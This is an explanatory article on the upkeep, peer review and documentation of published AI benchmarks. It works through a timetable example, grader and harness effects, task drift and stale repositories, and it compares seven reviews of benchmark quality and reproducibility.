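# Maintenance, peer review and documentation of published AI benchmarks

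## What a benchmark consists of and what keeps it usable

An AI benchmark is a set of test items with a metric and a procedure for producing a score. Researchers give different AI models the same items, score every model the same way and compare the results. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review of about 100 critical studies, traces the word to land surveying, where a "bench mark" was a horizontal groove used as a fixed reference point for measuring heights. An AI benchmark is less fixed because it has several parts, often in different places, and a change to any of them can change the score.

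*BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024), a study of benchmark quality, uses a definition with a further condition, that a community of researchers must have adopted the test as a shared way of comparing methods. Under this definition, a test becomes a benchmark only when other researchers adopt it, which mostly happens after its authors have finished the work.

### One question, from prompt to published score

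Suppose a benchmark has 200 questions about railway timetables. One item reads: "A train leaves at 22:50 and arrives at 01:25. How many minutes does the journey take?" The reference answer is 155.

The harness is the software that gives a model the benchmark's tasks, along with tools if the benchmark allows any. Developers often call the part that supplies the tools a scaffold. In this case the harness adds an instruction to work step by step and to finish with the word "Answer" and a number. The model writes a few lines of arithmetic and ends with "Answer: 155 minutes". The grader is the code, model or person that decides whether an answer counts as correct. Here it is a short script that compares the final number with the reference answer. The metric combines the 200 results into a single figure, here the percentage correct. The model gets 170 right, and its developer publishes a score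 of 85%.

A benchmark also has an environment and documentation. The environment is the computer, the installed software and any outside services the test needs while it runs. The documentation explains all the other parts to people new to the benchmark.

Removing flawed items can change a benchmark score even when the model stays the same. The example question does not say whether both stations are in the same time zone, so a model that allows for a time difference might answer 95 or 215. If ten of the 200 questions have this flaw, the model fails all ten, and the authors later delete them, its score rises from 85% (170 out of 200) to 89.5% (170 out of 190). *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) cites an estimate that about 5% of the questions in GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, are invalid.

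A mistake in the reference answers is harder to notice. If the authors typed 145, every model that does the sum correctly loses half a point. According to *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026), authors seldom revisit reference answers after release, and later benchmarks copy them, errors included. In *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), the best model's accuracy on 598 images from ImageNet-Hard, an image-recognition test, rose by 10.5 points when the scoring also accepted a label on which two judges agreed. Most benchmarks would probably show a smaller gain, because ImageNet-Hard was built from images that models get wrong, and these include mislabelled ones. The ranking of the models changed less than their accuracy did.

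The wording of the prompt matters less than one might expect, at least for simple tests and recent models. In *why benchmarking is hard*, Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently, compares four software libraries that run GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice questions. No two libraries used exactly the same prompt, and their default "temperature", which controls how random a model's choice of words is, ranged from 0 to 1. When the group tried different prompts and temperatures on one model, its average score varied between 74% and 80%, a difference too small to distinguish from noise with only 198 questions.

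Faulty graders can do more damage. A script that requires an exact text match would reject "155 minutes" if the reference answer is "155". Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a case from the company's own testing. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing research results, partly because the grader penalised "96.12" where the reference answer had more decimal places. The score rose to 95% after repairs to the grading and tasks and a switch to a less restrictive harness, so the 53-point gain can't be attributed to the repairs alone.

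The choice of metric can produce very different numbers from identical behaviour. If a model has a 75% chance of solving a task on each of three independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds, which developers write as pass@3, is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%. The chance that all three succeed, pass^3, is 0.75³, or about 42%. A metric collision occurs when two papers report such different quantities under the same name, for example "success rate".

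A harness that includes a calculator would presumably help a model answer questions about train times. On SWE-bench Verified, where models fix bugs in real software projects, Epoch AI reports that switching the harness alone changed scores by up to 11% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking.

Without documentation, a model's score of 85% is hard to use, because a reader would not know whether the test had 200 questions or 190, how many attempts the model had, or whether it could use a calculator.

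### Tasks that need running software

The timetable question is a fixed piece of text. An agent task instead requires the model to work through many steps, using tools, to bring about some result. An agent version of the question might tell the model to fetch the timetable from the railway's website, work out the journey time and save it in a file.

Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, break such a task into five components: an instruction, an environment with software already installed, an "oracle" (a solution known to be correct), a test that runs after the agent stops, and a budget of processor power, memory and time. If the railway redesigns its website, the oracle stops working and every model fails the item, even though nobody has edited the benchmark. This is task drift, a change in a task after release because something outside it has changed, such as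 a package or a website. Buchanan and colleagues found it in 12 of the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, even though people had reviewed the benchmark at length before release.

The computer an agent runs on is also part of the test. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports results from Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource settings, with the same model, harness and tasks. The score was 6 percentage points higher under the most generous setting than under the strictest. In one task, which involves fitting a statistical model, some AI models start by installing a large collection of data-analysis packages. This works with plenty of memory, but under a tight limit the memory runs out during installation, before the agent has written any of its solution.

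Outside changes can affect a benchmark even when its questions stay fixed, because the code that sends them to the model usually has dependencies, meaning outside software or services that it needs in order to run. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of code that uses OpenAI's Python library without naming a version. Such code could stop working when version 1.0 of the library came out. Users then patched it in different ways, and their results may no longer match. The usual precaution is pinning, which means fixing a dependency or an environment to one exact version.

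A list of questions can remain usable after the code released with it falls out of use. Epoch AI notes that evaluators no longer run GPQA-Diamond from its original repository. They write their own version, which is easy because the whole test is a template, a question and four possible answers. A task built around a website that no longer exists can't be recreated this way unless somebody kept a copy of the site. Even then, the frozen copy gradually becomes less like the environment in which people work.

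### Where the parts are and who looks after them

Authors typically describe a benchmark in a paper, often a preprint, which is a paper posted publicly before or without peer review. They usually put the benchmark's code and data in a repository, which stores the files online and records every change to them. Most use GitHub, a site for sharing code, or Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and models. Each recorded change, called a commit, is dated, so anyone can see when the benchmark last changed. A version is a named state of the benchmark, such as 2.0 or 2.1. Metadata are facts about the benchmark, such as its version, licence, language and size, stored in fields that a program can read.

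Most benchmark authors publish their files. Chu and colleagues looked for every benchmark on three safety problems of language models (prompt injection, jailbreaks and hallucination) that appeared between November 2022 and November 2024. Of the 31 they found, 27 had a public repository. The bigger difficulty is that the information is scattered. Reuel and colleagues had to assess each benchmark by hand because the websites, papers and repositories they read followed no standard structure. These sources can also be inconsistent. If the timetable benchmark's authors cut its repository from 200 questions to 190, a paper about it would still describe 200, and readers could tell which set a model was tested on only if each published score had a version number next to it.

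A benchmark's authors usually maintain it, and many of them are academics. Academic researchers produced most of the benchmarks scored in *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025). As an example of how such work is funded, Buchanan and colleagues, who repaired Terminal-Bench, acknowledge more than a dozen numbered US government grants, with labels such as "Misinformation Analysis" and "Energy-Efficient AI Hardware", a long list of companies, and a single grant with "benchmarks" in its name.

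Few benchmark authors seem to plan for the years after release. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2025) reviewed 56 medical benchmarks and found that 45 had no clear maintenance plan and 35 had no public channel for feedback. Authors may not know that anyone depends on their benchmarks. For *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), Li, Tang and colleagues interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks. One had put a benchmark on Hugging Face and presented it at a conference, but never found out whether other developers had taken it up.

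A benchmark can also rely on a large body of volunteers or on permanent paid staff, though an academic group may not have either. *Maintaining MTEB* (2025) reports that more than 170 people have contributed to MTEB, a benchmark for models that turn text into numbers so that software can compare meanings. At Anthropic, dedicated teams are responsible for the core of the company's internal tests, while product teams and subject experts write most of the tasks.

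The terms "stale", "abandoned" and "retired" are easy to confuse. A repository is stale if it has had no recorded change for longer than a limit the reviewer has set. A sound list of 200 questions could sit in a stale repository for years and do no harm. A benchmark is abandoned if it has faults that nobody responds to or repairs, and nobody has declared it retired. A benchmark is retired if its maintainers have said that people should no longer use it, and why.

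### From design to retirement

Reuel and colleagues interviewed more than 20 policymakers, developers, users and researchers and divided the life of a benchmark into five stages.

- **Design.** The developers decide what to measure and for whom, and choose the tasks, data and metric.
- **Implementation.** They collect the items, label them where necessary, write the evaluation scripts and try everything out.
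- **Documentation.** They describe the tasks, data and metric, record design decisions and known limitations, and explain how to run the test.
- **Maintenance.** After release they fix bugs, respond to users, update the documentation and check whether the benchmark is still relevant.
- **Retirement.** They withdraw it once models score near the maximum, the task has lost its relevance or something better exists. They archive the files and mark the benchmark as retired wherever people might find it.

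In practice, developers return to earlier stages. Correcting the 145 in the timetable benchmark would be maintenance, but it would also mean redoing part of the implementation, issuing a new version and changing the documentation. For maintenance, Reuel and colleagues require only a check within the past year that the code works, a channel for user feedback and a named contact. Even so, maintenance scored second lowest, after implementation, across the 24 benchmarks they assessed. They did not score retirement, because they could not assess it in benchmarks still in use. Retirement may well be the stage that developers skip most often. Li and colleagues observe that benchmarks have no equivalent of the conventions that software libraries use to number versions and warn users off old ones.

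### Who relies on the scores

Most people who use a benchmark score did not produce it. Model developers publish scores when they release a product, and researchers use them to decide what to work on. Companies also use scores to choose a model, and journalists use them to report on the state of AI, as *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) describes. Epoch AI runs many tests itself, but it also republishes results from leaderboards that benchmark creators maintain, and it relies on those creators to verify the results.

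Governments have also become involved in benchmarking. Eriksson and colleagues expect benchmarks to help show whether high-risk systems meet the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity requirements of the European Union's AI Act, and to help decide which general-purpose models pose systemic risks. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued draft guidance on automated benchmark tests in January 2026. In its announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST invites comments from procurement specialists and business decision-makers as well as the engineers who run the tests.

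The industry developers whom Li and colleagues interviewed did not use published benchmarks for their own safety decisions. They relied on internal tests, user logs and deliberate attempts to make their systems misbehave. Five interviews are too few to show how common that is. But a regulator or a hospital choosing a model generally has no such internal evidence, and is poorly placed to notice that a reference answer is wrong or that a website has moved.

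## How reviewers have assessed benchmarks

Since 2024, researchers have published at least seven sizeable reviews of AI benchmarks. Some reviewers scored or ran a few dozen benchmarks, while others catalogued hundreds and recorded a set of facts about each. Each review's percentages apply only to the benchmarks it covered, and reviewers chose benchmarks in very different ways.

### A checklist for 24 benchmarks

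Reuel and colleagues drew 46 criteria for a good benchmark from their interviews and the literature. They kept only criteria that developers control and that interviewees and authors agreed on, and left out choices whose merit depends on the situation, such as whether the questions should change over time. Fourteen criteria concern design, such as whether developers define the ability they are testing and report how well people do on the same items. The other 32 cover implementation, documentation and maintenance.

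A benchmark receives 15 points for meeting a criterion fully, 10 for meeting it partly, 5 if its developers mention the issue without addressing it, and 0 otherwise. Each stage's score is the simple average across the criteria that apply, and the reviewers regard 10 or more as reasonably good.

The replication criterion, for example, covers whether a benchmark has a script that reproduces the results in its original paper. Of the 24 benchmarks, 17 had no easy-to-run script and 4 had one for only some of the results, which leaves 3 with a complete one. Three full scores and four partial scores total 85 points. The published average of 3.75 implies a total of 90 points across the 24 benchmarks, so one of the other 17 presumably earned 5 points for at least mentioning replication.

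Sixteen of the benchmarks test foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. The other eight test more specialised systems, such as programs that learn to play video games.

| Average score (out of 15) | Design | Implementation | Documentation | Maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 24 benchmarks | 10.8 | 6.2 | 10.1 | 9.6 |
| The 16 for foundation models | 10.6 | 5.5 | 10.3 | 9.1 |
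| The 8 for other systems | 11.2 | 7.5 | 9.9 | 10.6 |

Implementation scored so low partly because replication scripts were missing. Few developers had protected their questions against leaking into training data, for instance by encrypting them. Only 3 of the 24 repositories displayed a build status, which shows whether the latest change passed the automatic tests. Documentation scored better on average, but almost no benchmark came with standardised metadata. For 14 of the 24 benchmarks, the developers had neither run the same model several times nor reported statistical uncertainty, so readers could not tell a real difference between two models from noise.

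MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice exam questions, had the lowest overall score, 5.5. GPQA, the larger set that GPQA-Diamond comes from, scored 11.0. The developers of GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini had all reported results on both without mentioning any difference in quality.

Reuel and colleagues also combined the last three stages into a usability score. Benchmarks with better designs tended to be more usable, with a correlation of 0.69 across all 24. Among the eight specialised benchmarks, the correlation was 0.48, which is not statistically significant for such a small group.

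The usability score is a poor guide to how well a benchmark is maintained, because only three of its 32 equally weighted criteria concern maintenance. If all 32 apply, a benchmark that fails those three loses only about 1.4 points out of 15. Developers could also raise their scores by meeting the easiest criteria first, since each counts the same. The reviewers concede this, but argue that even such a benchmark would be better than one that met no criteria.

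The scoring was fairly careful. Three authors first scored the same benchmark to see where they read the criteria differently. At least two authors then assessed each benchmark and had to agree on a final score. The choice of benchmarks is a bigger limitation, because the team gave priority to those in common use. Obscure benchmarks may well do worse, since their developers hear from fewer users.

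These results are best read as a record of 2024. The preprint of the paper by Reuel and colleagues has 46 criteria and 24 benchmarks, while the abstract in the conference proceedings has 40 and 25. The team also set up a website, BetterBench, with a database of assessments that it promised to update. Developers can submit new benchmarks or ask for a reassessment, so a score on the site may differ from the one in the paper.

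### Running the code of 31 benchmarks

Reading a repository shows whether it contains a script, but finding out whether the script works requires running it. Chu and colleagues ran the scripts for benchmarks on their three topics: prompt injection (hiding instructions in text that a model reads), jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its safety rules) and hallucination (the invention of facts). They searched two academic search engines with a set of keywords for each topic and found 39 papers. They kept 31 after excluding surveys, papers on unrelated subjects and papers that only used someone else's benchmark. They describe the resulting set as a census, not a sample.

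For comparison, they collected 382 papers on the same topics that did not introduce a benchmark, 168 of which had public code. They took these papers from four curated reading lists on GitHub because the search method they had used for the benchmark papers returned too many results, about 37,100 for hallucination alone. All 31 benchmark papers were also on those lists, so both groups come from the better-known part of the field.

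A junior and a senior doctoral researcher separately tried to run each repository's example scripts on a server with four A100s, which are expensive AI chips. They gave up on code that still didn't work after four hours. The manual checks took more than 220 hours in all. When their results differed, the study used the better one. The published figures are therefore close to a best case, and someone with a smaller machine or less time would probably fail more often.

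The two reviewers mostly agreed. On whether the code ran, their Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, was 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement. For the installation guides it was only 0.47, although they disagreed about just 2 of 24 repositories. When almost every repository gets the same rating, two people would agree most of the time by chance, so a couple of disagreements lower kappa sharply.

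Chu and colleagues also checked the code with Pylint and Radon, two programs that look for errors and needless complexity in code without running it. The study is limited mainly by its scope, which is three topics up to the beginning of November 2024. Because it includes 31 benchmarks, a single one changes any percentage by about three points.

### Catalogues of safety and medical benchmarks

*AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) catalogues 195 safety benchmarks released between 2018 and 2026. One sheet lists details of each benchmark, such as its languages, licence and number of items. Another gives each metric's formula and notes how it departs from the usual definition. Further sheets cover the papers and repository activity. The catalogue's weaknesses are important because few other reviews cover so many aspects of upkeep at once.

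The catalogue has one author, Solanke, who described it in a preprint. Solanke set fixed lists of permitted values for some fields and used an extraction prompt, a standard set of instructions for recording traceable entries and explicit formulas. The paper does not mention a second person checking the entries. It gives no search terms or inclusion rules, and relies on a linked online workbook for the data. Readers cannot tell from the paper alone what share of all safety benchmarks the 195 in the catalogue represent.

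Solanke also sorted the benchmarks into four tiers: 7 "Popular", 68 "High", 94 "Medium" and 26 "Low". The last three describe complexity, but "Popular" depends mainly on how widely researchers have adopted or cited a benchmark, and a benchmark that qualifies goes in that tier whatever its complexity. The report documenting this method covers only 176 benchmarks, and Solanke leaves rerunning the analysis on all 195 to a later version.

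The search behind a second catalogue, *SafetyPrompts*, is much easier to follow. Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues reviewed 144 datasets for testing or improving the safety of language models, published between June 2018 and December 2024. They accepted only text datasets that anyone could download from GitHub or Hugging Face. In January 2024 they listed 44 datasets on a website and advertised it on Twitter and Reddit, which brought in 51 more. They found another 49 by following the references in the accompanying papers. Two authors reviewed every candidate, and the team recorded 23 facts about each accepted dataset and published its reasons for each exclusion.

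Röttger and colleagues chose this method because a keyword search returns thousands of irrelevant papers and still misses relevant datasets that never mention "safety". But their list probably favours datasets known to people who follow such discussions online. They also wrote to everyone whose dataset had no licence, and at least five of them added one, so the published licence figures are better than those the reviewers first found. The team deliberately did not judge quality.

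Comparing the two catalogues suggests that Solanke's is missing recent benchmarks. Solanke counts 57 new benchmarks in 2023 and 18% fewer in 2024, and takes this as a sign that the field is moving from expansion to consolidation. Röttger and colleagues instead found an increase, from 43 datasets in 2023 to 59 in 2024. Six of their 144 datasets were for training alone, but that is too few to explain the difference. If Solanke's catalogue is missing recent benchmarks, it over-represents older ones, whose repositories have had more time to become inactive.

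The largest survey of medical benchmarks comes from *InclusionMed* (2026), which ranks AI models on healthcare tasks. To find suitable benchmarks for the ranking, the InclusionMed collaboration collected 388 candidates published between May 2023 and September 2026 from the literature, public platforms and suggestions. Of these, 370 date from 2025 or 2026, so the survey mostly covers very recent benchmarks.

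Language models summarised each candidate on a "benchmark card" linked to the original sources, and an AI agent then assessed the cards against six criteria, such as relevance to healthcare and permission to use the data. For the first three criteria, the researchers spot-checked the agent's decisions to exclude a benchmark. They also reviewed the candidates and made the final choice at every stage. The paper doesn't report how often the cards contained mistakes, so the margin of error in the survey's percentages is unknown.

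Eight candidates passed the audit, and the team ran eight AI models on each. It rejected a benchmark if the three best models all scored at least 85 out of 100, or if the scores were too close together (a standard deviation of 4 points or less). Three benchmarks failed the first test and one failed the second, which left four of the original 388 candidates in the ranking. Some of the other 384 were excluded because they duplicated what the ranking already covered or had become too easy for current models, not because they were bad.

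### Reviews of whether benchmarks measure the right thing

Two further reviews are mainly about validity, or whether a score supports the claims people make with it. Validity is separate from upkeep. In the timetable benchmark, correcting a wrong reference answer is upkeep, while validity concerns whether 200 sums about departure and arrival times show that a model can plan a journey, which does not depend on how often the repository is updated.

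*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that school pupils sit without calculators. The examiners therefore choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A benchmark built from AIME questions would not predict how well a model handles larger numbers, even if every question and answer were correct.

The team started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search of titles and abstracts reduced these to 2,189. GPT-4o mini, a small language model, cut the list to 522, and human reviewers chose the final 445. A group of 29 experts then answered a set of questions about each benchmark.

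The reviewers found that 78% of the papers defined what they were trying to measure, but almost half of those definitions were contested, such as that of "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, such as writing a working database query. About 41% used at least some constructed tasks, such as questions about what the characters in an invented conversation believe. All the items in 12% of the benchmarks came from readily available data. About 53% of the papers offered evidence that their benchmark was valid, and 32% compared the models with people.

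Only 16% used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare results, which is the finding with the most direct bearing on published scores.

Bean and colleagues' selection process is the best documented of the seven, but their coding was only moderately consistent. Most papers had one main reviewer, and the average kappa was 0.52 for the 46 papers that the team had reviewed twice. Differences of a few percentage points between their categories therefore mean little. The review also leaves out preprints, specialist journals and most benchmarks from company laboratories.

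Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, compared 210 safety benchmarks with the way engineers assess risk. They first examined which risks the benchmarks could detect. Most of them, 170 (81%), tested only for predefined risks, for example with a fixed list of known jailbreak prompts. Another 33 searched for new forms of a risk that researchers already expected, for example by using software to rewrite prompts until one works. Five covered problems that are familiar elsewhere in machine learning but that safety tests usually ignore, such as inputs unlike the training data. Only two could reveal something nobody had anticipated, one of them by testing how several models interact.

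Yu and colleagues' second finding was that only 36 of the benchmarks distinguished degrees of harm, and only 14 of those based the distinction on earlier research, an industry standard or a usage policy. In 166 benchmarks (79%), the main or only result was a simple rate, such as the share of attacks that succeeded. With such a metric, an insult can count as much as working instructions for a weapon. They also found that 143 benchmarks (68%) tested single exchanges, although people usually have longer conversations with these systems.

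A calculation in the paper shows that refusal rates can mislead when some kinds of request are much more common than others. In one benchmark, Claude 3 Haiku refused 80.6% of requests for sexual content and 84.8% of requests involving violence or extremism, which suggests similar safety in both categories. But in a large collection of real conversations, sexual content made up 5.93% of queries and violence or extremism 0.79%. Multiplying these shares by the model's failure rates implies that failures involving sexual content would make up about 1.15% of all queries and those involving violence or extremism 0.12%, nearly a tenfold difference. These figures come from the appendix; a table in the main text swaps the two refusal rates. The paper stresses that the collection is not a representative sample, so the size of the gap is only a rough guide.

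The percentages in this review are rough estimates. Yu and colleagues searched six conference and paper collections as well as preprints, then coded benchmarks in batches until new batches stopped revealing new patterns. That happened after about 160 benchmarks, and they continued to 210 to make sure. This method is sound for finding what kinds of problem exist, but it doesn't produce a random sample, so it is less suited to measuring how common each problem is. Yu and colleagues describe their counts as indicative trends.

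Neither review reports how many repositories are stale or how much of the code still runs. Reuel and colleagues did not try to judge validity, because that would require experts in each subject. A benchmark could therefore do well in one kind of review and badly in the other.

### Why the percentages cannot be pooled

| Review | Population | How the reviewers chose it | Who assessed it | Main weakness |
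|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuel and colleagues | 24 benchmarks of all kinds | Priority to those in common use | At least two authors each | Small, dated, equal weights |
| Chu and colleagues | 31 safety benchmarks, 2022–2024 | Keyword search on three topics | Two people ran the code | Narrow scope, best result kept |
| Solanke | 195 safety benchmarks, 2018–2026 | No rules in the paper | One author, with an extraction prompt | Unknown coverage |
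| Röttger and colleagues | 144 open safety datasets, 2018–2024 | Public suggestions and references | Two authors per candidate | Text only, no quality judgements |
| *InclusionMed* | 388 medical benchmarks, 2023–2026 | Literature, platforms, suggestions | Language models, with human review | Unknown error rate |
| Bean and colleagues | 445 language-model benchmarks, 2018–2024 | Keyword search of six conferences | 29 experts, mostly one per paper | No preprints, moderate agreement |
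| Yu and colleagues | 210 safety benchmarks | Keyword search, coded until no new patterns | All authors, with cross-checks | Not a random sample |

The four safety reviews have 580 entries between them, but many are duplicates. ToxiGen, a test for hateful language, is in the collections of Solanke, Röttger and Yu, and BBQ, a test for social bias, is in those of Reuel, Röttger and Yu. A combined percentage would count the best-known benchmarks two or three times, and these are probably not typical in how well people maintain them.

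The reviewers also disagree about what a safety benchmark is. Thirteen of the 31 benchmarks that Chu and colleagues studied concern hallucination, whereas Röttger and colleagues excluded tests of factual accuracy unless they had a direct link to safety. Solanke's catalogue includes metrics from SimpleQA, which tests short factual answers, and from a benchmark of financial knowledge. Yu and colleagues use a broad definition that includes fairness, privacy and robustness.

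Some reviews cannot show how common a property is among benchmarks because they selected for it. Röttger and colleagues included only publicly available datasets, and Bean and colleagues included only peer-reviewed benchmarks. Averaging their results with those of other reviews would overstate how many benchmarks are public or peer reviewed.

Even within one review, a percentage can change a great deal with the denominator. *InclusionMed* reports that 88% of its 341 medical benchmarks include English, but also that English makes up 65% of "language assignments", a count in which a benchmark in three languages appears three times. Similarly, Chu and colleagues report that 39% of papers (12 of 31) have code that runs without changes. The figure would be 50% if they had counted only the 24 benchmarks that released any code.

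A pooled figure can be uninformative even when two reviews address nearly the same question. Reuel and colleagues found repeated runs or some measure of uncertainty in 10 of 24 benchmarks (42%), while Bean and colleagues found statistical tests or uncertainty estimates in 16% of 445. Pooling the two gives about 17%, close to Bean and colleagues' result because their sample was much larger. The gap between 42% and 16% is more informative than the average. It could mean that well-known benchmarks report uncertainty more often, or that Reuel and colleagues used a looser criterion by also accepting repeated runs.

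All seven reviews also count each benchmark once, no matter how many people use it. Röttger and colleagues checked the release documents of 29 leading models in July 2024 and found results for only 14 open safety datasets, six of which appeared just once. TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, appeared eight times. Most of the datasets in their catalogue did not appear at all. The share of benchmarks in a catalogue that are neglected could therefore be very different from the share of published scores that depend on neglected benchmarks, which none of the seven reviews measures.

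## Inactive repositories and code that does not run

The date of a repository's last change is the easiest sign of neglect to measure. Of the 195 safety benchmarks in the catalogue, Solanke counted 137 (70%) with a stale GitHub repository and 96 (49%) with a stale Hugging Face dataset. The two counts add up to 233, so at least 38 benchmarks have both.

These counts show how recently people edited the files, but not whether the benchmarks still work. Chu and colleagues tried to run the code of 24 safety benchmarks and got 21 to work, nine of them only after repairs.

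### How long is too long

Solanke's paper does not state how long a repository had to be inactive to count as stale, and there is no standard limit. GitHub's *Announcing the Stale Repos Action* (2023) describes a tool that lists inactive repositories. Users can set the limit in days, and the sample configuration uses 365. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, offers a similar check for software projects, with a default limit of 71 weeks (about 16 months).

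A one-year limit would classify many benchmarks as stale even though their developers had maintained them responsibly. More benchmarks in the catalogue date from 2023 than from any other year, and the paper appeared in April 2026. A 2023 benchmark whose developers maintained it for a full year after release and then stopped would have a stale repository by then.

The result also depends on what counts as activity. The tools from GitHub and MITRE look for changes to the code. GitHub's *Additional repository metrics available via GraphQL API* (2023) describes a broader measure that also counts opening an issue (a public report of a problem), taking part in a discussion, and proposing or reviewing a change. GitHub recommends this measure for finding projects that may be unmaintained, but it could mislead for benchmarks. A user who opens an issue to report that the code no longer works makes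 the repository look active, even if nobody replies.

Solanke's percentages are also flawed because the paper does not report how many of the 195 benchmarks have a GitHub repository. If 20 had none, for example, 78% of the existing repositories would be stale, not 70%.

The 96 stale datasets are probably less worrying than the 137 stale GitHub repositories. Code needs updates when the software it depends on changes, whereas test items should stay the same unless somebody finds a mistake.

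### Stale, abandoned, finished and broken

An inactive benchmark may have nothing wrong with it. A benchmark is finished if its authors have stopped changing it because it needs no further work, and broken if it doesn't work when somebody follows its instructions. These conditions can overlap, and each requires a different check.

| Condition | Meaning | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Stale | No recorded change for longer than a set limit | Look up the date of the last change |
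| Abandoned | Faults that nobody answers or repairs, and no retirement notice | Find a fault, then look for a response |
| Finished | No recent changes because it needs none | Check the items and run any code |
| Broken | Does not work when a user follows the instructions | Run it |

A correct answer file is finished, even if nobody has updated its repository for four years. According to MITRE's documentation, work on software sometimes stops because the software is complete, though inactivity is a concern in most cases. That is reasonable guidance for companies judging the risk of relying on other people's programs, but a list of questions and answers carries much less of that risk.

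A benchmark that nobody has changed can also break when the software it depends on changes. Researchers use CoNLL-2003, a set of news texts with labels on the names of people, places and organisations, to test whether software can find such names. The copy on Hugging Face relied on a loading script, a small program that fetches and arranges the data. Version 4.0.0 of Hugging Face's "datasets" library dropped support for these scripts, so that copy stopped loading.

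In *Cannot load Conll2003*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum, a reply suggests going back to version 3.6.0 of the library or loading another copy of the data that needs no script. *Dataset scripts are no longer supported*, a thread about the same change, includes a warning that users may have to downgrade a second library as well. The change broke the usual way of loading the texts and labels but did not affect their quality. People answered the question and a working copy was available, so the benchmark was not abandoned.

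Frequent changes can also cause problems. MTEB, a text-embedding benchmark with more than 170 contributors, is very active. Its maintainers acknowledge in *Maintaining MTEB* that they sometimes put incompatible changes into minor releases, which by convention should be safe to install. They made most of these changes while reorganising the code to cover more languages. Regular users found this confusing and frustrating, and the maintainers have since paid more attention to compatibility.

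MTEB also gave some models wrong scores, although its repository was active and its code ran. These models are designed for text that begins with a short prefix, such as "query:". Until the maintainers added support for prefixes, a family of models called BGE scored well below the results its developers had reported.

It can be hard to tell whether a benchmark has been abandoned, even after a closer look. In 2025 Jeff Ding, a political scientist, checked on three Chinese safety benchmarks for *Abandoned?*, an issue of his newsletter ChinAI. The repository of Flames, a test of whether models' values match people's, had not changed since December 2023. The one for SuperCLUE-Safety had not changed since January 2024, when an update only added a new batch of models. Ding decided that "abandoned" was probably too harsh, partly because developers can still run such tests themselves. To settle the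 question, someone would have to check whether either benchmark has unrepaired faults.

The third benchmark, from a government-affiliated think tank called CAICT, had new results every quarter, but its coverage shrank. The first round, in April 2024, included topics such as "appeal for power", while the update for the first quarter of 2025 covered only hallucination.

### From "stale" to "unreliable"

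It is tempting to conclude from Solanke's counts that most safety benchmarks give unreliable scores. That conclusion depends on five premises.

1. Nobody has changed the repository for a long time. The dates of the commits establish this once the reviewer has set a limit.
2. The benchmark has a fault. An outside change may have broken the code, or some reference answers may have been wrong from the start. To find out, somebody has to run the code and check the answers.
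3. Nobody has repaired the fault elsewhere. Other people often keep working copies, as they did for CoNLL-2003.
4. The fault changes scores. Code that crashes wastes people's time but produces no score, so it misleads nobody. Code that runs and gives a wrong result is more dangerous, and so is a hasty repair that alters the test.
5. People still use the faulty version. Evaluators no longer run GPQA-Diamond from its original repository, for instance, so a bug in that code would have little effect on new scores.

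Solanke's counts show only that the repositories have not changed. Running the code can show whether it has a fault that stops it from working. Finding out whether a fault changes scores is harder, because it requires running a faulty and a repaired version on the same model and comparing the results.

Staleness could still be a useful warning sign if stale repositories were broken more often than active ones. Chu and colleagues recorded the time since the last commit and whether the code ran, but their paper does not compare the two. It does break down the results by publication date. The code ran for 87.5% of the benchmarks from the second half of 2023 and 83.3% of those from the first half of 2024, so the older code did no worse. This is weak evidence because the two groups contain only 9 and 16 papers. Publication date is also a poor substitute for the date of the last commit, since some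 authors keep working on a benchmark for much longer than others.

### What happened when researchers ran the code

In Chu and colleagues' study, two testers followed the instructions in each repository, used the recommended settings and asked for access to data or models where necessary. They had four hours per repository, and the better of their two results counted.

The test is fairly lenient. An example script may use only a small part of a benchmark, and a script that finishes without an error may not reproduce the scores in the paper.

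The published results are percentages of papers for each of the three topics. They correspond to these whole numbers:

| Topic | Papers | Public repository | Repository with code | Code ran | Ran without changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Jailbreaks | 12 | 9 | 9 | 8 | 4 |
| Hallucination | 13 | 12 | 9 | 7 | 5 |
| All | 31 | 27 | 24 | 21 | 12 |

Four papers had no public repository, and the repositories for three of the hallucination benchmarks contained no code. Of the 24 benchmarks with code, 12 ran as released, nine ran after repairs and three never ran.

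The paper's headline figure of 39% is a share of the 31 papers. As a share of the 27 repositories, it would be 44%.

Chu and colleagues also write that 61% of the repositories require modification before they can run, but that figure counts all of the remaining 19 papers, including seven that had no code to modify. Only 12 repositories had code that failed as released.

A patient expert could get most of this code to work (21 of 24, or 88%). Setting up the code and running the example script took the testers about two hours on average.

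Chu and colleagues surveyed 42 safety researchers, and 32 said that when using a repository is optional, they typically spend less than two hours finding out whether it is usable. Thirty-six would accept code that runs after some debugging, and 38 wanted a minimal example to try.

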